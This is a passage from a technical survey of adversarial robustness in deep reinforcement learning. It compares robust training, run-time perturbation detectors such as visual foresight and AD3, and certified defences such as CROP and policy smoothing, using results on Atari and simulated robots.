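GRAD took about 20 hours on one NVIDIA V100 graphics card for each of the smaller robots and about 40 hours for Ant or Humanoid. PROTECTED takes about twice as long as PA-ATLA or WocaR.

Liang and colleagues found that WocaR needed about half as much experience as the ATLA methods on the simulated walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah, but three quarters as much on Ant. On Atari games, WocaR took 18 hours to train a DQN agent, about as long as RADIAL. Liang and colleagues had no ATLA result for DQN because alternating training would take a lot of computation there.

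### Attackers that the agent has not met

An agent can learn to withstand the attacker it trains against without becoming robust to attacks in general. Liu and colleagues attacked four kinds of agent with newly trained attackers, using the same perturbation budget for each. Each cell of the table gives the return under the direct attacker, the kind ATLA trains against, followed by the return under PA-AD, the kind PA-ATLA trains against. The ATLA agents in the table have both memory and a smoothness penalty.

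| Robot | ATLA | PA-ATLA | WocaR | PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 / 1,232 | 1,529 / 2,521 | 2,390 / 2,579 | 2,526 / 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 3,663 / 1,224 | 3,450 / 2,248 | 3,770 / 2,722 | 6,085 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,058 / 2,576 | 4,872 / 3,840 | 5,365 / 4,269 | 5,089 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 3,765 / 220 | 3,694 / 2,986 | 3,822 / 3,164 | 4,524 / 4,312 |

On Ant, the ATLA agent kept most of its return under the direct attacker but almost none under PA-AD. PA-ATLA transferred better overall, as Sun and colleagues also found. It scored slightly below ATLA under the direct attacker but well above it under PA-AD. On Hopper, though, the PA-ATLA agent did much worse against the direct attacker than against PA-AD, which it had trained with.

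WocaR never trains against an attacker, yet it had higher average returns than PA-ATLA under PA-AD on all four robots. The difference on Hopper was well within the variation between episodes. Output bounds may transfer better because they don't depend on what one attacker has learned.

PROTECTED had the highest return in seven of the eight comparisons. On Walker2d, part of its lead comes from walking better even without an attack, when it earned 6,319 and WocaR earned 4,156. Its figures appear to leave out the episodes it needs to find the right policy.

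## Detecting perturbations at run time and proving limits on the damage

A designer can also leave the trained agent unchanged and add a check that runs while the agent acts. The check has to finish before the agent's next decision, so it has the same deadline as the attack.

### Visual foresight

In a video game, the next frame is largely predictable from the last few frames and the agent's actions. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) uses this predictability to test each frame for an attack as it arrives.

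1. Before deployment, train a network to predict the next frame from earlier frames and actions.
2. When a frame arrives, run the policy on both the received frame and the predicted one.
3. Add up the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold, treat the received frame as perturbed and choose the action from the predicted frame.

Suppose the policy gives three actions probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% on the predicted frame, but 10%, 80% and 10% on the received one. The differences add up to 1.6, out of a possible 2, so the check raises an alarm.

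The earlier frames may contain perturbations too. Lin and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the attacker computes those perturbations to fool the policy rather than the predictor.

They trained a predictor on a million frames for each of five Atari games and attacked DQN agents with a budget of 0.003. Foresight generally detected successful perturbations better than three methods that examine one image at a time. The agents also kept playing well when a large share of their frames were attacked. Choosing a random action after each alarm worked much worse, so the predicted frames were essential. In Pong, detection got worse when the predictor was less accurate, which makes the method hard to use in places as varied as a city street.

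### Foresight and smoothness training under universal perturbations

Tekgul and colleagues reimplemented visual foresight and tested it against universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns an attacker computes in advance. They also tested SA-DQN agents, which were trained with a smoothness penalty at a perturbation budget of 1/255, or about 0.004. The table gives average returns over ten games. Under these attacks, the undefended Pong agent averaged −19.8 or less at every budget shown.

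| Game and defence | Budget | No attack | FGSM | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, foresight | 0.01 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −21.0 |
| Pong, foresight | 0.02 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 9.4 | 5.3 | −20.5 |
| Pong, foresight | 0.05 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 7.6 | −14.1 | −21.0 |
| Pong, SA-DQN | 0.01 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong, SA-DQN | 0.02 | 21.0 | −14.6 | −20.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
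| Pong, SA-DQN | 0.05 | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| Freeway, foresight | 0.01 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 20.9 |
| Freeway, foresight | 0.02 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 4.4 |
| Freeway, foresight | 0.05 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 29.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, SA-DQN | 0.01 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Freeway, SA-DQN | 0.02 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 30.0 |
| Freeway, SA-DQN | 0.05 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 21.1 |

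Foresight restored the full return in Pong under FGSM, even at the largest budget. But at a budget of 0.01, even with foresight, UAP-S and UAP-O left the agent roughly level with its opponent, and OSFW(U) made it lose every point. This is probably because a universal perturbation adds the same pattern to every frame the predictor receives, so the predicted frame may also contain the pattern and lead to the same wrong action. Tekgul and colleagues note that foresight also depends on the predictor's accuracy and on the threshold, so a more accurate predictor might have improved the results.

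SA-DQN won every point in Pong with perturbations of size 0.01 and lost nearly every point at 0.02. Oikarinen and colleagues also saw it fail at 5/255, or about 0.02. In Freeway it withstood attacks until the size reached 0.05, where its return fell to 21.1 under every attack in the table. The attacks may all have pushed the agent into the same fixed behaviour, such as always moving forward.

### AD3: unusual sequences of actions

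Tekgul and colleagues also propose AD3 (action distribution divergence detector), which ignores the images and uses only the agent's actions. The defender records 12 episodes without an attack and calculates how often each action follows each other action. Another 24 clean episodes show how much these frequencies normally vary, which sets a threshold. During use, AD3 compares the current episode's frequencies $p$ with the normal ones $q$ by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single set of outcomes is

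$$D = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Suppose an agent normally repeats its last action 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.002 if it does so 88% of the time in the current episode, and 0.51 if it does so only 50% of the time. AD3 raises an alarm when the divergence is above the threshold for most of a set period.

Tekgul and colleagues tested AD3 with three agents and five attacks in each of three games. In Pong, AD3 detected every attack without a false alarm. In Freeway, it gave no false alarms but missed between 20% and 50% of the attacked episodes in three of the 15 combinations of agent and attack. Breakout was harder because attacked games often ended before AD3 had seen enough actions. For the DQN agent in Breakout, AD3 detected every episode under four of the attacks, but only 70% of its alarms were correct. Under the fifth, OSFW(U), it detected 20% of attacked episodes, and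 only 20% of its alarms were correct.

The false-alarm rate depends on how many of the test episodes were clean. If half were clean, and 70% of alarms were correct with no attacks missed, the detector raised a false alarm in about 43% of clean episodes. At that rate, if an agent were attacked in one episode out of a hundred, only about 2% of alarms would be real. AD3's settings were also chosen for each agent and game by searching for the best detection scores, so it could perform worse against a new attack.

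In Pong, AD3 skips the first 400 decisions and then needs another 200, so the alarm probably comes after about 40 seconds, halfway through a game of 1,250 decisions. The agent can then stop playing, and Tekgul and colleagues count a stopped game as not lost. By that measure the agent lost no games, but it could have been about ten points behind when it stopped.

### Fitting the check between two decisions

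Neither study reports how long its check takes. AD3 only updates a small table of counts, which should take almost no time. Foresight has to run a frame predictor, but the predictor uses only past frames and actions, so the agent can predict the next frame and work out how it would respond before the real one arrives. In Pong, it has most of the 67 ms between decisions to do this.

A detector that checks the received frame can't start until the frame arrives. One detector that Lin and colleagues used for comparison runs the agent's network 30 times on each frame, with parts of the network randomly switched off. The Pong DQN agent takes 0.4 ms per pass, so 30 passes would take about 12 ms of the 16.7 ms between frames, unless the defender runs them in parallel.

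### Reconstructing the clean observation

Newer defences try to recover the true observation from the altered one. Several use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data in many small steps. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) trains one on observations from an agent that is not under attack. When an altered observation arrives, the model denoises it for a fixed number of steps and produces a set of plausible true states. The agent uses the whole set as its belief about the current state.

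The method assumes that altered observations look unlike any state the agent could reach. This is reasonable for an image with faint noise, but a false position on a grid looks as valid as the true one. The denoising steps must also run one after another once the observation arrives, and the paper says this overhead makes the diffusion model "less suitable for real-time decision-making".

*Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025) presents CaDiff, which treats the attacker's perturbation as part of the noise to remove. It lets the number of denoising steps differ from the number of noising steps, and it has a bound on the error in the value estimated from the denoised state. Attackers can also use diffusion models, as in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A denoiser would likely leave an altered observation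 unchanged if it looks like a real one.

### Attackers who know about the check

Lin and colleagues tested foresight only against an attacker who did not know about it, but they describe two ways an attacker could adapt. The attacker could start several frames early and corrupt the predictor's input frames, or compute the perturbation through the predictor and the policy together, so that the predicted frame also leads to the wrong action. They expected starting early to make the attack easier to notice, and they knew of no case in which anyone had manipulated a predictor in the second way. The later results in Pong weaken this reassurance, because universal perturbations defeated foresight even though the attacker had not taken the predictor into account.

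An attacker can evade AD3 by perturbing fewer observations or by steering the agent with a few targeted changes. Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge both but did not test either. They argue that attacking less often does less damage. This is true when the frames are chosen at random, but in the earlier experiments on five Atari games, attacking a well-chosen quarter of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them.

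Lin and colleagues also suggest defending agents by making perturbations slower to compute. A diffusion denoiser should do this, for the same reason that PGD was slow against Diffusion Policy, but it would not stop an attacker who prepares a fixed pattern in advance.

### Certifying a single action

A check that catches today's attacks may miss a new one. A certificate is a proven limit on what any perturbation within a given budget can do. For large networks, the usual method is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the network's outputs. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of these noisy copies, so it can change the average only slightly. *Position* (2025) gives the standard form of the guarantee for image classifiers.

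Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, apply the idea to DQN agents. The agent averages each action's Q-value over noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the averages for the best two actions, rescaled so that all Q-values lie between 0 and 1. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

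$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\Big)$$

can change the action, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $q_1 = 0.7$, $q_2 = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the certified radius $r$ is 0.026. More noise increases $\sigma$ but also tends to bring the two averages closer together, so the best amount depends on the agent and the game.

In Freeway, RADIAL agents reached a radius of 1.6 with $\sigma = 1$, and SA-DQN agents exceeded 2.0 with $\sigma = 4$. A perturbation of length 1.6 spread evenly over one 84 by 84 frame changes each pixel by 0.019, or about 5/255. Noise with $\sigma = 1$ has a standard deviation equal to the whole range from black to white, and these agents played just as well with four times as much. They may therefore have relied very little on the picture, which is possible in a game where moving forward often earns points.

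In Pong, the guarantees cover only tiny perturbations. Wu and colleagues found that a $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited most agents. With their 10,000 samples and margin for sampling error, the radius cannot exceed about 2.25 times $\sigma$, or 0.07 for the largest of these values. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is a change of at most 0.0008 each, or a fifth of a grey level. This is smaller than the perturbations with which FGSM often halved the scores of undefended agents.

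The radius in Pong also varies during play. It is largest as the ball approaches the agent's paddle and smallest when the ball has just left the paddle or is off the screen. The guarantee is therefore strongest when a wrong move would lose the point.

Running the network on 10,000 noisy copies took 2 to 9 seconds, or 30 to 135 decision intervals in Pong. At the faster speed, about 330 copies would fit between two decisions. With so few copies, the margin for sampling error would be wider, so the two averages would have to differ by 13% of the full range to certify anything, compared with 2.4% for 10,000 copies.

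### From certified actions to a certified return

If the attacker's budget is below the smallest radius in an episode, no action changes, and in a deterministic environment the return stays the same. But if even one action can change, the agent may reach states that the original episode never visited, where the radii from the original path don't apply. In the delivery example, certificates for every decision on the road don't protect the robot if the attacker can force it onto the bridge at the start.

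Wu and colleagues deal with this by searching every path an attacker could cause. At each state, they use the radii to list the actions the budget allows and follow each one. They then take the lowest return they find. If two actions are possible at each of 200 steps, there are $2^{200}$ sequences, although the search can skip many of them. The search took between a few hours and five days per experiment. It covers only one starting state and needs a simulator that can return to earlier states.

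In Freeway, the search guaranteed that a RADIAL agent would score at least 2 points over 200 steps against perturbations of length 1.2 at every step. In Pong, it could guarantee more than zero points only for very small perturbations.

The statistical confidence also shrinks as the search goes on, because each radius comes from random samples and has a small chance of being wrong. If each is correct with 95% confidence and an attacker could change the action at 20 states, the confidence in the whole result is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%.

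### Policy smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return directly and let individual actions change. Their agent adds one random draw of noise to each new observation and acts on the result. The average is over whole episodes, which the defender simulates beforehand. The attacker has a total budget $B$ for the episode and can divide it between observations as desired:

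$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\eta_t\|_2^2} \;\le\; B.$$

If some outcome, such as winning, has a probability of at least $p$ without an attack, then under any such attack its probability is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big).$$

An agent that wins 95% of the time is guaranteed to win at least 74% of the time when $B = \sigma$ and at least 36% when $B = 2\sigma$. To bound the average return, the defender applies the formula to the probability of exceeding each possible score and combines the results.

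The proof has to cover an attacker who watches the agent and adapts to the noise the agent has already drawn. One of Wu and colleagues' methods also smooths whole episodes, but they say its guarantee doesn't hold against such an attacker. Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting cannot break their bound. In the worst case, the attacker does just as well by using the entire budget on one number in the first observation.

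This method easily meets the deadline because drawing noise once per frame takes almost no time. Before deployment, though, the defender needs to run 10,000 simulated episodes, which took a little over an hour for a version of Pong that ends after one point.

In that version, the guaranteed return exceeded what an undefended agent earned under an actual attack. In the full game, which is played to 21 points, the guarantee was useless. Kumar and colleagues explain that the proof allows for environments where one early perturbation ruins all later rewards, whereas each point in Pong is almost independent of the ones before it.

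Guaranteeing performance against even small perturbations requires a lot of noise. An attacker who changes every pixel of a frame by 0.001 makes a perturbation of length 0.084, or 0.84 in total over the roughly 100 frames of a single point. To guarantee the 74% above, the agent would need noise with $\sigma = 0.84$, nearly the whole range from black to white, and would still have to win 95% of the time without an attack despite this noise. Over 21 points, the same attack uses about 4.6 times the budget, and the guarantee falls below 1% with the same noise.

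Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) argue in *ReCePS* that dividing returns at thresholds discards useful information, so they calculate a bound from the sampled returns by solving a convex optimisation problem. They report tighter bounds than earlier methods and extend the guarantees to other norms and to attacks on the agent's actions. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) instead trains agents to have larger certified radii. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) keeps the total budget but bounds a risk-sensitive measure of return instead of the average.

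### Attacking a smoothed agent

Kumar and colleagues also attacked their own agents with full knowledge of the defence. The attacker averaged the network's output over 128 noisy copies at each gradient step, which takes more computation than an ordinary gradient. The agents did much better than the certificate guaranteed, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the guarantee was too low or the attack too weak. The attacker can target only the network's average response, while the agent acts on a single noisy observation that the attacker cannot predict.

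*Breaking the Barrier* (2024) found that earlier work had overestimated the robustness of smoothed agents, and it introduced a stronger attack designed for them. It also found that existing smoothed agents earned low returns even without an attack. It proposed two methods, S-DQN and S-PPO, that build smoothing into training. Under the strongest attack, S-DQN agents earned 2.5 times as much as the best earlier smoothed agents, and S-PPO agents earned 1.8 times as much.
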